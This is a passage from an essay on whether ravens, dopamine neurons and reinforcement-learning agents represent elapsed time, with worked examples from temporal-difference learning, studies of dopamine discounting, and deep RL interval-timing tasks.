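Critics have used the behaviour of ravens to argue that birds do take account of future times. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017, *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*) taught hand-raised ravens to open a box of food with a stone and to trade a bottle cap for food with a person. They then offered the birds a tray with the useful object, three useless ones and a less attractive piece of food they could eat at once.

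In one experiment, the box or the person appeared 15 minutes after the choice. The ravens took the stone in 73.8 per cent of the stone trials and the bottle cap in 73.2 per cent of the bottle-cap trials, and ate the food in the rest. In another experiment, they walked past the box or the person just before choosing and could use the object straight away, and they took it in every trial.

Kabadayi and Osvath argue that if the object simply had a value of its own, the ravens would have chosen it equally often in both experiments. They conclude that the birds take into account how far away a future event is. In a commentary on Hoerl and McCormack's theory, they complain that the theory ignores the role of the delay.

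Hoerl and McCormack answer that the reward was closer in space as well as time when the ravens had just passed it, so the results don't show that the delay made the difference. They also argue that even a real effect of delay would not require the birds to represent a future time. Nobody can tell a raven that the box will be back in 15 minutes, so the bird has to learn from experience. A timing mechanism could affect this learning so that the bird values a tool less if it brings food only after a wait.

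Temporal-difference learning shows how this could work. Suppose the food in the box is worth 1 and the food on the tray 0.4, and the bird discounts by a factor of 0.95 per one-minute step. If the box opens on the fifteenth step, taking the stone is worth 0.95¹⁴ = 0.49. If it opens on the first, taking the stone is worth 1. Now add a common rule for making choices, which favours the better option more strongly as the gap between the values grows:

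P(stone) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

If β is 11.6, the bird takes the stone 73 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.09 and over 99 per cent of the time when it is 0.6. These numbers were hand-picked to fit, so they aren't evidence about ravens, but they show that a learner without any representation of a delay could produce the pattern.

Hoerl and McCormack's account still has to explain why the ravens took the useful object on the first trial of the no-wait experiment, before that experiment could have taught them anything. A learner can have separate values for "stone on the tray" and "stone on the tray, box nearby". In training, the birds had used the objects with the box or the person right there and had received food at once, so the second situation could have had a high value from the start. If so, the closeness in space not only confounds the result but also determines which of the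 bird's learned values applies.

The delay may not have mattered at all. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the experiments with a learning rule that has almost the same form as the temporal-difference update but no discounting:

Δ*w* = α(*u′* + *w′* − *w*)

Here *w* is the learned value of an object or situation, *u′* is the inborn value of what comes next, and *w′* is its learned value. A similar rule governs the value of each action. Lind simulated 500 ravens, with a value of 6 for the better food and 2 for the worse. Their choices of the useful object dipped in the experiment with the 15-minute wait and became nearly perfect in the one without it, as the real ravens' choices did. The simulated ravens did worse than the real ones with the stone, and their dip with the bottle cap was smaller.

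Lind gives reasons for the pattern that don't involve weighing a delay. The experiment without a wait came last, after an overnight test in which the birds had earned more food with the same objects. It also rewarded them every time they chose the right object, whereas in the earlier experiments they had to choose it both before and after the wait to get a single reward. Hampton likewise denies that the study demonstrates planning.

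Both real ravens and Lind's artificial ones can still learn to wait. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* describes how a similar learner acquires self-control. At first it waits only by chance, and when it does, it takes the larger reward. The situation just before the reward gains value, which then reinforces the waiting that led to it.

Hoerl and McCormack agree that many other studies have found animals to be sensitive to the length of a delay. This sensitivity needs an explanation even though the raven evidence is weak, and they can accept temporal-difference learning as one.

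### News about a delay

A better test would use the fact that a simple temporal-difference learner learns about changes only by experiencing them in order. Suppose our agent has learned the chain, with a value of 0.81 for A. We then start it in C several times, and it must now pass through six extra states before the reward. The value of C falls from 1 to 0.531. The correct value of A is now 0.9⁸ = 0.430, but the agent still has 0.81 stored because it hasn't been through A or B since the change.

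If we now offer the agent a choice between entering A and a reward of 0.6 on the first step, it will choose A and do worse, even though it has experienced everything it needs to make the better choice. More passes along the chain would correct this, but a person who learned that the last train of a journey now takes six hours longer would take that into account before leaving home. The jays that found rotten crickets in one tray and stopped searching for crickets in another seem closer to the person than to this agent.

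This matters for Brown's argument because maximising *expected* utility normally means doing what is best given one's evidence. The simple learner does this only once its values reflect the evidence. Programmers can fix this with model-based methods, which give the agent a model of which states follow which, so that it can work out the new value of A as soon as it knows about C. But an agent that stores "C comes after B" seems to have a state whose accuracy depends on the order of B and C.

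A deflationist might answer that the model is more like a building plan, which shows that the kitchen leads to the garden without representing time. This is plausible when the agent can choose whether to move from B to C, but much less plausible when B and C are events it can't control, such as a flash and a bang. Brown's possibility result is therefore most secure for an agent that has finished learning and whose world has stopped changing. The more quickly an agent can respond to new information, the harder it is to describe everything it stores without mentioning time.

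### Keeping to a plan

The idea that rationality across time consists only in maximising discounted reward is open to a different challenge. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, a 2026 conference abstract, considers someone who has to do something unpleasant before Friday. The person could put it off each day from Monday to Thursday, at a growing risk that something will get in the way. Yet people can decide to do such things early in the week, and then do them.

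A reinforcement learner can handle part of this. Suppose that filling in a form gives a reward of −2 on the day the agent does it and 10 on Saturday, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9 per day. On Monday, Saturday's reward is worth 5.9, so filling in the form immediately is worth 5.9 − 2 = 3.9. Waiting until Tuesday is worth 5.9 − 1.8 = 4.1 if there is no risk of losing the opportunity. With a 1 per cent risk, waiting is still slightly better, but with a 10 per cent risk its value drops to 3.7 and the agent should act on Monday.

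The abstract discusses this appeal to risk and two other explanations. One is that a person who acts early must have found the task less of a burden than the alternatives. The other is that people simulate the early action in advance and learn to treat it and its results as a single chunk. The abstract rejects all three because they treat every decision as a choice about the next move. A person who decides on Monday to fill in the form on Tuesday does not decide again on Tuesday morning. The intention has to survive tiredness and temptation, so memory must store the commitment as well as facts about rewards.

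Brown could reply that an ideally rational agent has no use for such commitments. If its discount factor and rewards are stable, its preferences about Tuesday won't change between Monday and Tuesday. Commitments help agents whose motivation fluctuates, and whether a remedy for this weakness is part of rationality is debatable. Some commitments also don't need a date. An agent can store "do it after the next breakfast" in memory until breakfast triggers it. The challenge shows that discounted reward may leave out something human agents need, but it doesn't show that the missing element must be a representation of time.

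### Stays of different lengths

Everything so far has depended on steps of equal length. In real life, a bird may spend two seconds in one situation and two minutes in the next. Daw, Courville and Touretzky, in *Timing and Partial Observability in the Dopamine System*, use a version of temporal-difference learning, known as semi-Markov, that allows for this. The agent updates a state's value when it leaves the state, and the target becomes

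γ^τ(*r* + V(*s′*))

where τ is how long it stayed. The reward comes at the end of the stay, so this version discounts it for the whole stay, including the first step.

Suppose a state lasts one second on half of visits and five seconds on the other half, and then brings a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 per second, the target is 0.9 after a short stay and 0.590 after a long one, so the correct value is the average, 0.745. A fixed discount per visit would give the same target every time. If long stays became more common, the correct value would fall, but the agent's estimate would fall with it only if something in the agent differed between long and short stays.

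The agent need not store a number of seconds. It could start a trace at 1 when it enters a state and let the trace shrink by a tenth every second. When the agent left, the trace would equal γ^τ, and multiplying it by *r* + V(*s′*) would give the target. This is a readout, since the agent combines the level of a timing process with other quantities. But the trace has only one use, and we could also describe it as a valve that slowly closes and lets less of the reward through.

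Alternatively, the agent could make an ordinary update every second while it waits in the same state. It would then need no trace, but long stays would produce more updates than short ones and distort the result. In the example, the value would settle around 0.75 instead of 0.745. The method is exact only when the chance of leaving is the same at every moment.

Animals do not seem to learn by such fixed ticks. If an agent divides a wait into one state per tick, a longer wait contains more states, and value takes more trials to travel back through them. Value reached A on the third pass in the chain of three states, but it would have needed six passes in a chain of six. Daw and colleagues note, however, that Gallistel's work suggests that speeding up or slowing down all the events does not change how many trials animals need. *A matter of time* describes recent support from Harris and Gallistel's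 experiments with rats. How quickly the rats learned that a light predicted food depended on the ratio between the wait from one meal to the next and the wait from the light to the food.

The semi-Markov version avoids this problem because learning happens when a state ends, however long it has lasted. But sometimes nothing visible marks the end. If food is late, it may still be coming, or it may never come. Daw and colleagues therefore give their system an internal model that includes the probability of every possible duration for each state.

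Suppose a wait lasts either two or four seconds, with equal probability, and food comes at the end nine times out of ten. After two seconds without food, either the wait was short and ended without food (probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05), or it is long and still going on (probability 0.5). So the chance that it is already over is 0.05/0.55, or about 9 per cent. After four seconds without food, it is certainly over.

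A deflationist could reproduce this one inference by linking each stage of a fading trace to a learned estimate of whether food is still coming. But in the model of Daw and colleagues, the same stored probabilities also determine how much to discount the reward when the length of the stay is uncertain. If the system learned that long waits had become more common, it would expect food for longer and also place less value on the wait. The system uses the same state to predict food and to discount reward, and that state can be wrong about how long something lasts, so it is difficult to describe without saying that it represents a duration.

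## Dopamine neurons and the expected moment of reward

Temporal-difference learning is also an influential theory of how the brain learns. The firing of midbrain neurons that release dopamine often resembles the algorithm's prediction error. The theory is relevant to timekeeping because these neurons react when an expected reward fails to come, even though nothing in the animal's surroundings changes at that moment.

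### A burst and a dip

The first evidence came from recordings of single neurons in awake monkeys, reviewed in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010). In a typical experiment, a light or a tone comes shortly before a drink. At first, the neurons fire in a short burst when the drink arrives. After training, they fire at the cue and hardly respond to the drink. If the drink does not come, their activity drops "at the precise time that this reward should have occurred" (*Dissociable Reward and Timing Signals in Human Midbrain and Ventral Striatum*).

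The prediction error behaves in the same way. It is positive when a drink or a promising cue comes as a surprise, zero when a drink arrives as expected, and negative when an expected drink is missing. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that, as monkeys worked through a task with several steps, the size of the dopamine response closely followed the size of the error at each step.

### An empty delay

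Suppose a monkey in a quiet room hears a brief tone three seconds before it gets a drink. If the monkey's states include only what it can see and hear, it has one state for the tone and one for the quiet. The same quiet fills the three seconds before the drink and the long gap between trials, so the quiet state has a single value, *v*. The prediction error at every silent moment is γ*v* − *v*, which is small and always the same, so the algorithm can't produce a dip at the third second.

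Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity*, point out that "the only thing that changes consistently" between the cue and the reward "is time itself". They conclude that the brain must have an internal clock that tracks the time since the cue.

Modellers usually add a chain of extra states, known as a tapped delay line or a complete serial compound. The tone switches on unit 1, which gives way to unit 2 after a second and then to unit 3, and the drink arrives as unit 3 switches off. With a drink worth 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the units end up with values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, like the states A, B and C in the earlier chain. The prediction errors are then as follows:

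| Moment | First trial | After training | After training, no drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone switches on unit 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Unit 1 gives way to unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2 gives way to unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 3 switches off, drink due | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Real animals time less sharply than this, so later models use overlapping traces called microstimuli, which rise and fall at different delays after the cue. Traces that peak later are broader, so the model's predictions become less precise as the delay grows, much as the timing of rats and pigeons does.

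### The third unit after the tone

Cone and colleagues describe a unit of this kind as representing the time of the cue plus three steps, and there is a good reason to do so. The state C in a maze can represent a place, but units 2 and 3 are active during an empty delay, when the monkey's surroundings stay the same. If these units represent anything about the monkey's situation, they can differ only in how long ago the tone sounded.

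But the algorithm works even if the units don't represent anything. It needs a different unit to be active at each moment, and each unit to be active at the same point in every trial. It would compute the same values and errors if the units were replaced by three smells that a machine released one after another, or by a fixed routine of grooming and pacing like the one in Killeen and Fetterman's theory.

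The chain also lacks many abilities we would expect of a system that represents three seconds. If the drink moves one second later, unit 4 starts with no value, however much the system has learned about unit 3. Microstimuli would pass on some of this learning, but only because they overlap. Each cue has its own chain, and the third unit after a tone has nothing in common with the third unit after a light. Learning about a three-second wait after the tone therefore doesn't help the system learn about a three-second wait after the light. Unless other parts of the brain treat the two units alike, it is enough to describe each as a link in its chain.

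Experiments on rats suggest that the brain handles the timing of a predicted reward separately from its amount. After damage to the ventral striatum, a region that receives much of the midbrain's dopamine, dopamine neurons still responded when the number of rewards changed but not when the timing did. So the timing can fail on its own, though its source could still be a chain of units or something more like a clock.

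### A time code that develops with training

Cone and colleagues doubt that any brain could have such chains ready-made. An animal can't know in advance which sights and sounds will lead to food, so every sight and sound would need a chain before learning began. Each chain would have to cover the longest delay the animal could learn, and its units would have to fire in the same order day after day despite noise in the neurons.

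Cone and colleagues simulated a single network like Buonomano's, with a different pattern of activity at each moment, to see whether it could keep time for all cues. The network had fixed connections and received three cues, A, B and C, of which only C led to a reward, one second later. The activity after C depended on whether A had come before B or B before A. No pattern reliably marked a particular time since C, so the network could not replace a chain.

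Recordings from animals also suggest that the time code develops with training. Researchers have found neurons that fire one after another between a cue and a reward, but mostly in animals that have already learned the association. When the delay becomes longer, the sequence in the striatum stretches to fill it, while the one in the hippocampus rearranges.

Cone and colleagues therefore propose a theory called FLEX, in which the time code is itself learned. Their main simulation has a reward one second after a cue and works like this:

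1. The cue briefly activates a group of neurons called Timers, which excite one another.
2. The reward causes a release of dopamine, which strengthens the connections between the Timers. They stay active a little longer on the next trial, until their activity lasts about as long as the delay.
3. Other neurons, called Messengers, fire as the Timers fall silent. They learn to excite inhibitory cells, which hold back the dopamine neurons at that moment.
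4. When the reward arrives on time, its effect on the dopamine neurons and the inhibition roughly cancel out. When it doesn't arrive, only the inhibition remains, and the dopamine neurons dip.

Cone and colleagues say that the trained Timers represent the expected delay, but nothing in the model counts steps or stores a number of seconds. Training makes the Timers' activity last as long as the delay, and the end of that activity triggers the inhibition. *Minimal Circuit Model of Reward Prediction Error Computations* uses a similar mechanism, in which connection strengths change depending on the gap between the end of the activity and the reward. A tuned timer is therefore enough to produce the dip.

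FLEX and temporal-difference learning make different predictions about how the total response changes early in training. In the table above, the errors add up to 1 on the first trial and 0.73 after training. In temporal-difference learning, this total never exceeds the response to the first reward. In FLEX, the total rises temporarily because the response to the cue grows before the response to the reward shrinks. Cone and colleagues found such a rise when they reanalysed data from several earlier experiments.

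### Working back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the prediction-error theory altogether. They propose that animals start from a reward and learn what tends to come before it. Suppose a bell rings 100 times, food follows 10 of the rings, and food never comes without the bell. The bell leads to food only 10 per cent of the time, but it precedes food every time. An animal that has learned how often the bell precedes food can use Bayes' rule to work out how often food follows the bell:

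P(food after bell) = P(bell before food) × P(food) / P(bell) = 1 × 10/100 = 0.1

In this theory, known as ANCCR, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its causes. Jeong and colleagues compared the theories in eleven tests on mice, measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. In one test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random moments, on average 12 seconds apart. The dopamine response grew as the mice received more drops, whereas a prediction error should be largest for the first drops and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar.

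In another test, Jeong and colleagues taught mice that sugar water came 3 seconds after the start of a tone, then permanently moved it to 9 seconds. A chain of units predicts a dip in dopamine at 3 seconds, at least until it has learned new values. They found no dip there, although they did find one in a separate experiment when they left out the sugar water. On their theory, the mice had replaced the old delay with the new one in their model of the task.

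ANCCR has more temporal content than the algorithm it would replace. The animal first learns that the tone causes sugar water, and then separately learns that the sugar water comes three seconds after the tone. The second thing it learns can be wrong about a duration. Learning which cues come before a reward requires less temporal content. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, the theory uses a memory trace that fades at a rate adjusted to the interval between rewards. If the trace of the bell is still strong when food arrives, the bell must have come before the food, and the animal doesn't need a record of when the bell rang.

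Defenders of temporal-difference learning have answered with an experiment. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) taught mice that an odour led to water 75 per cent of the time, then gave some of them extra water on other trials. When the extra water came without warning, the mice licked less after the odour, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different odour announced the extra water, the mice licked as much as before, and the dopamine response fell less. In both groups the original odour had come before half of all the rewards, so working back from the reward to the odour doesn't explain the difference.

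Temporal-difference models can explain this result if they also include states for the gaps between trials. But a model with a chain of units spanning the whole gap predicted a drop in both groups, because it in effect gave the mice perfect timing. Models of this kind fit the mouse data only if they represent time less precisely.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) has since added support for ANCCR. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, were each followed by sugar water half the time. Some mice then heard only A, without sugar water, until they stopped responding to it. When the sugar water returned, they relearned A within a few trials. Other mice continued to get sugar water after B while A went unrewarded, and they relearned A as slowly as they had first learned it. ANCCR predicts this slow relearning, because every reward that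 comes without A weakens the link from the reward back to A. Relearning was also slow when the rewards after B began more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to A, which is hard to explain if mice only learn what follows each tone.

### Rewards that come far apart

How much mice learn from each reward also challenges temporal-difference learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, gave groups of mice the same tone and sugar water but left different gaps between trials. They counted the trials the mice needed to start licking at the tone.

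| Gap between trials | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 |
| 60 seconds | 94 |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 |

In the first four groups, the mice needed about an hour and a half of training, regardless of the gap. Mice with 60-second gaps had ten times as many trials in that time as mice with 600-second gaps, but learned no sooner. The rule that learning takes a fixed amount of training time breaks down for the hour-long gap, where it predicts learning after 1.3 trials. Having fewer trials per day can't explain the pattern, because mice with 60-second gaps and only six trials a day learned as slowly per trial as the others with 60-second gaps.

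The time between rewards affects learning speed more than the time between tones does. When sugar water followed only half the tones, the mice needed 45 rewards to learn instead of about 90. Theories like Gallistel's, which rely on the ratio between two waits, predict no change in the number of rewards needed, because leaving out half the rewards doubles both waits. With extra deliveries of chocolate milk, the mice learned about sugar water only slightly more slowly, in 12 trials, so they seem to keep the two rewards mostly separate.

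Burke and colleagues derive the rule from ANCCR. The animal constantly updates its estimates of how common bells and food are, but it updates the link from food back to the bell only when food comes. For the estimates and the link to reflect the same stretch of the past, the link has to change more at each reward when rewards are rare.

A simpler mechanism could have the same effect. Suppose that something the brain needs for learning about sugar water builds up steadily, and that each delivery uses it up. Ten times as much would build up in 600 seconds as in 60, so the mouse would learn ten times as much from each delivery. A limit on how much can build up would also explain why the hour-long gap helped less than the rule predicts. The mouse's learning would depend on the time between rewards without anything in the mouse representing that time.

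In the mice that got sugar water after half the tones, dopamine began to respond to the tone after about 25 trials without sugar water, but the dip appeared only after 107 such trials. In simple temporal-difference learning, the dip should appear no later than the response to the tone, because the unit just before the reward gains value before the tone does. Mice seem to learn that sugar water is coming many trials before its absence at a particular moment affects their dopamine neurons.

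### What two discount factors reveal

A single value is not enough to determine the delay to a reward, but two values with different discount factors can be. Suppose one learner multiplies a reward by 0.8 for every second of delay, and another multiplies it by 0.4.

| Reward | Value at 0.8 | Value at 0.4 | Ratio of the second value to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 after 1 second | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
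| 1.25 after 2 seconds | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 1.56 after 3 seconds | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| 2 after 1 second | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The first learner gives the first three rewards the same value. The ratio tells them apart, because it halves with each extra second. Doubling the reward doubles both values and leaves the ratio unchanged. For a reward of size *R* after *t* seconds,

V₂/V₁ = *R*γ₂^*t* / *R*γ₁^*t* = (γ₂/γ₁)^*t*

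and so *t* = log(V₂/V₁) / log(γ₂/γ₁). Anyone who knows *t* can then work out the size of the reward as V₁/γ₁^*t*. Neither learner stores a delay, and each uses the ordinary update rule with its own fixed discount factor.

If rewards might come at several different times, two values are not enough, but the values from a larger set of discount factors can be used to recover how much reward to expect at each moment. Mathematicians call such a set of values a Laplace transform, and they call the calculation that recovers the timing an inverse Laplace transform.

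In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) had already built an agent with many discount factors to explain why people and animals discount steeply at first and more gradually later. The average of the two learners above also does this, losing 40 per cent of its value in the first second of delay but only 24 per cent of what remains in the fourth.

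### Dopamine neurons with different discount factors

In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) found such a spread of discount factors in dopamine neurons. Eight mice learned that each of four odours predicted water after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). Of the 78 dopamine neurons recorded, 50 responded clearly enough to analyse. Some responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew.

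The neurons' discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. For a neuron with a factor of 0.77, water 3.75 seconds away has 38 per cent of the value of immediate water, compared with only 2 per cent for a neuron with a factor of 0.35.

Masset and colleagues then tried to recover the delays from the neurons' responses to the odours. They estimated the neurons' discount factors from half the trials and applied an inverse Laplace transform to the responses in the other half. The recovered delays closely matched the real ones, but not when the researchers shuffled which response belonged to which neuron.

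In another task, mice moved along a virtual corridor towards water. Some neurons became more active along the way and others became less active, and different discount factors can explain both patterns. If the value rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in one step, a neuron with a discount factor of 0.9 has an error of 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04, and one with a factor of 0.7 has an error of 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.08. Across the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the discount factors in the two tasks were correlated (*r* = 0.45), which suggests that discounting is partly a fixed property of each cell.

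*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* describes how a circuit could set a discount factor without storing the number anywhere. When a dopamine neuron's input rises, its activity first increases and then drops below its usual level. The discount factor is the size of the increase divided by the size of the drop, so an increase of 8 spikes and a drop of 10 would make it 0.8.

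However, the timescale also seems to depend on the environment. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that dopamine rose steadily as mice approached a reward in a virtual corridor, but only when the gaps between trials were short.

In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) studied predictions about the timing and size of rewards together. Their supplementary table lists 43 identified neurons from six mice. According to the Champalimaud Foundation (2025), where the team works, the neurons as a group encode a map of possible rewards across time and size.

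Such a map contains more than an average delay and an average size. Suppose one cue leads equally often to a small reward after two seconds or a large one after six, and another leads equally often to a large reward after two seconds or a small one after six. The averages are the same for both cues, but an animal that prefers to get rewards sooner should choose the second cue.

### Timelines of past and future

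The same mathematics can describe memory. *Learning temporal relationships between symbols with Laplace Neural Manifolds* (Howard, Esfahani and colleagues, 2023) relies on the idea, familiar from Howard's *Memory for time*, that neurons whose responses fade at different rates keep a record of the past. Suppose two traces of a bell start at a strength of 1 and shrink to 0.8 and 0.4 of their strength every second. After three seconds they are at 0.512 and 0.064, and the ratio of the second to the first, 0.125, corresponds to three seconds.

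In Howard and colleagues' model, a second set of neurons forms a timeline of the future and works like a set of values with different discount factors. As time passes, the traces of a past event weaken and the activity for an expected event grows. They admit that this growing activity is especially hard to build into a neural circuit.

The model uses the past to predict the future. If food comes three seconds after a bell, the bell's traces have been fading for three seconds when the food arrives, and the model links that pattern of traces with food. When the bell rings again, this link produces the pattern for food three seconds ahead.

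Another population of neurons then converts these patterns into activity at particular points on the timeline. Howard and colleagues compare this population with time cells, which are neurons in the mammalian brain that fire at particular times after an event.

This model is hard to describe without attributing temporal content to it. Every event has a place on the same scale, so "three seconds ahead" means the same for food as for a flash of light, whereas the third unit in separate chains did not mean the same thing from one chain to another. The model can also correctly predict food but get the timing wrong.

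### Whether the brain uses the ratio

Masset and colleagues could work out a delay from information in the dopamine neurons, but that doesn't mean the mouse's brain works it out too. The cook could label the stew in two inks that fade at different speeds. A visitor could calculate the stew's age from the ratio of the inks, even without knowing how thickly the cook had written. But if the household only checks whether the label is still legible, the ratio doesn't affect what anyone eats.

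Masset and colleagues built artificial agents that use the ratio. In one task, an agent used three discount factors to learn the value of a cue, and a separate network learned to report when the reward would come, regardless of the reward's size. That report can be wrong about a delay, so it has temporal content.

For the mice, Masset and colleagues did this calculation themselves, and they leave open what the brain does with the signals. The mice started licking later when an odour predicted a longer wait, but that timing may not come from these signals. The researchers also measured discounting from the mice's licking, and it did not correlate with the discounting of the animals' neurons.

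Fast and slow dopamine signals may not reach the same place. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine works over different timescales in different parts of the rat striatum, with the shortest in the dorsolateral part. A process that compared fast and slow signals would then have to bring them together from different regions.

An experiment could test whether anything in the brain uses the ratio of the two signals. Suppose a mouse has learned values of 0.8 and 0.4 for an odour that predicts a reward of 1 after one second. An experimenter then weakens only the second signal, to 0.2. If the brain just adds the signals, the total falls from 1.2 to 1, and the mouse should treat the odour as slightly less promising. If the brain uses their ratio, the mouse should expect a reward of 1.25 after two seconds and start licking a second later.

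## Neural networks trained on tasks that need timing

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial neural network, set any unit to any value, and run the same trial again. They can weaken one signal and leave the others alone with a line of code, which is hard to do with dopamine signals in a mouse. Several teams have therefore trained networks on the interval tasks that psychologists give to animals, then looked for what keeps time inside the networks.

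### Reproducing an interval

Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, adapted a task used with people and monkeys. The agent looked at a screen and chose small eye movements. A red flash started an interval of 10 to 100 frames (about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds), and a yellow flash ended it. The agent then had to wait for the same length of time before moving its gaze to a green target, and it earned a reward if its wait was close enough to the interval.

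The study compared two kinds of agent. A recurrent agent has units whose activity feeds back into the network at the next step, so it can carry information forward. A feedforward agent chooses each movement from the current picture alone. The recurrent agent became almost perfect, even on intervals it had not seen in training. The feedforward agent learned more slowly and less precisely, but still did surprisingly well for a system without memory.

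The agent kept time by moving its gaze. After the red flash, its gaze moved along a fixed path across the screen. At the yellow flash, it switched to another path that led to the target, and it took longer to get there the longer it had followed the first path. The only record of the elapsed time was where the agent was looking. Deverett and colleagues compare this to rats that timed an interval with a fixed routine of movements, which is also how Killeen and Fetterman thought animals keep time. The agent's waits varied more when the interval was longer, as people's and monkeys' waits do.

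The recurrent agent kept its gaze near the centre of the screen. The main pattern in its internal activity grew steadily after the red flash, reversed at the yellow flash, and returned to its starting level after the same amount of time had passed again. An hourglass can reproduce an interval in the same way. Sand runs down during the interval, and if someone turns the glass over at the end, the sand takes the same time to run back. This works for new intervals too, without anyone knowing how long they are. So the agent's success with new intervals doesn't show that it used a duration as a quantity.

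Deverett and colleagues also built an agent with fixed random recurrent connections. It learned as well as the ordinary recurrent agent. After a flash, the random connections apparently produce activity that changes regularly enough for the trainable layers around them to use. A network can therefore contain a good timing process before it has learned anything about time.

### An oven without a timer

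*Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) sets its timing tasks in a small simulated kitchen. An agent puts an onion in an oven, waits for it to become soup, and delivers the soup. In the basic task the soup takes a fixed number of steps, between 4 and 24, and nothing shows when it is ready. There is no penalty for trying the oven early. The agent without memory tried it repeatedly from the start, which earns the reward without timekeeping. Recurrent agents with enough units waited before trying it, and they waited longer when the soup took longer. None of them fully reproduced the scalar property found in animals.

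Pednekar and colleagues tested whether an agent used its own movements as a clock by counting the different sequences of movements it made while the soup cooked, across several starting positions. A count near one suggests a fixed routine, and a high count suggests internal timing. The larger recurrent agents had high counts. But an agent that paced up and down from one starting position and left and right from another would also get a higher count, even though it was using its movements as a clock both times. A better test would be to replace the agent's movements with random ones and see whether it still checked the oven at the right moment.

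An earlier agent from the same group, described in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), kept time by an internal rhythm. It received a video one frame at a time and had to mark every fourth frame. Its recurrent units came to oscillate with a period of four frames, and those that oscillated most strongly had the most influence on the choice to mark a frame. The agent did as well on a blank video, so it wasn't relying on the pictures. Like the hamster's daily clock, though, this rhythm gives only a phase, which is the same at the fourth, eighth and twelfth frames.

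### One path at different speeds

The networks in Bi and Zhou (2019), *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, had to retain an interval through a delay and then reproduce it. Two pulses 600 to 1,200 milliseconds apart marked the interval. A go signal followed after a delay of unpredictable length, and the network had to respond when the same interval had passed again. An hourglass could do this only if someone stopped the sand during the delay.

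The trained networks worked in three stages:

1. Between the pulses, activity ran through the same series of patterns on every trial, so the pattern at the second pulse depended on how long the interval had been.
2. During the delay, the network settled into one of a row of nearly steady states, ordered from the shortest interval to the longest.
3. After the go signal, it ran through another series of patterns, at a speed inversely proportional to the interval.

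Other networks judged which of two intervals was longer. The first interval again set the network's speed. If it lasted 800 milliseconds, the network would reach a critical state 800 milliseconds into the second interval. If the second interval lasted 1,000 milliseconds, the network had passed that state by the end and answered that the second was longer. If the second lasted 600 milliseconds, the network hadn't reached the state and answered that the first was longer. These correct answers depended only on whether the network had passed the critical state.

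The steady state during the delay is the best candidate for temporal content in these networks. It outlasts the interval that produced it and later determines the length of another wait. If noise pushed it toward the state for a different interval, the network would respond too early or too late. A deflationist can still call it a speed setting fixed by the first interval, because the network doesn't use it for anything else.

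### What a probe can find

Claims about what a network represents often rest on probes. A probe is a simple decoder, typically a weighted sum, that researchers fit to a network's internal activity to estimate some quantity, such as the number of steps since a cue. If its estimates are accurate on new data, the activity carries information about that quantity.

Probes find time very easily. Suppose a unit jumps to 1 when a cue appears and keeps 80 per cent of its activity at each further step. A probe that multiplies this activity by −7.3 and adds 7 gives these estimates:

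| Steps since the cue | Activity | Probe's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 4.6 |

Every estimate is right when rounded to whole steps. The estimates would still be right if the unit had no outgoing connections, or if the network used it only to avoid pressing a button twice in a row. The probe resembles the colour chart on the refrigerator door, except that the researchers can use it and the rest of the network can't. A probe can estimate elapsed time from any state that changes regularly and doesn't return to an earlier value. For example, a thermometer in a cup of tea can show how long ago somebody poured it, even though the tea doesn't represent the time.

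Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, show that time can be decoded from agents even when their task doesn't require timing. They trained some agents to compare the durations of two stimuli. Others had to remember a stimulus through a delay and then choose the one they hadn't seen, which requires no timing. Both groups developed units that peaked at particular moments, like time cells in the brain, and units whose activity rose or fell steadily. In untrained networks, almost every unit met the usual criteria for a time cell.

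The decoder's accuracy also didn't predict the agent's mistakes. Lin and colleagues fitted the decoder to trials in which an agent had compared two durations correctly, and it decoded elapsed time equally well in trials where the agent had chosen wrongly. The mistakes may have arisen when the agent compared the durations, so this doesn't prove that its choices were independent of the decoded signal. But a decoder that is equally accurate whether the agent succeeds or fails is poor evidence about how the agent does the timing task.

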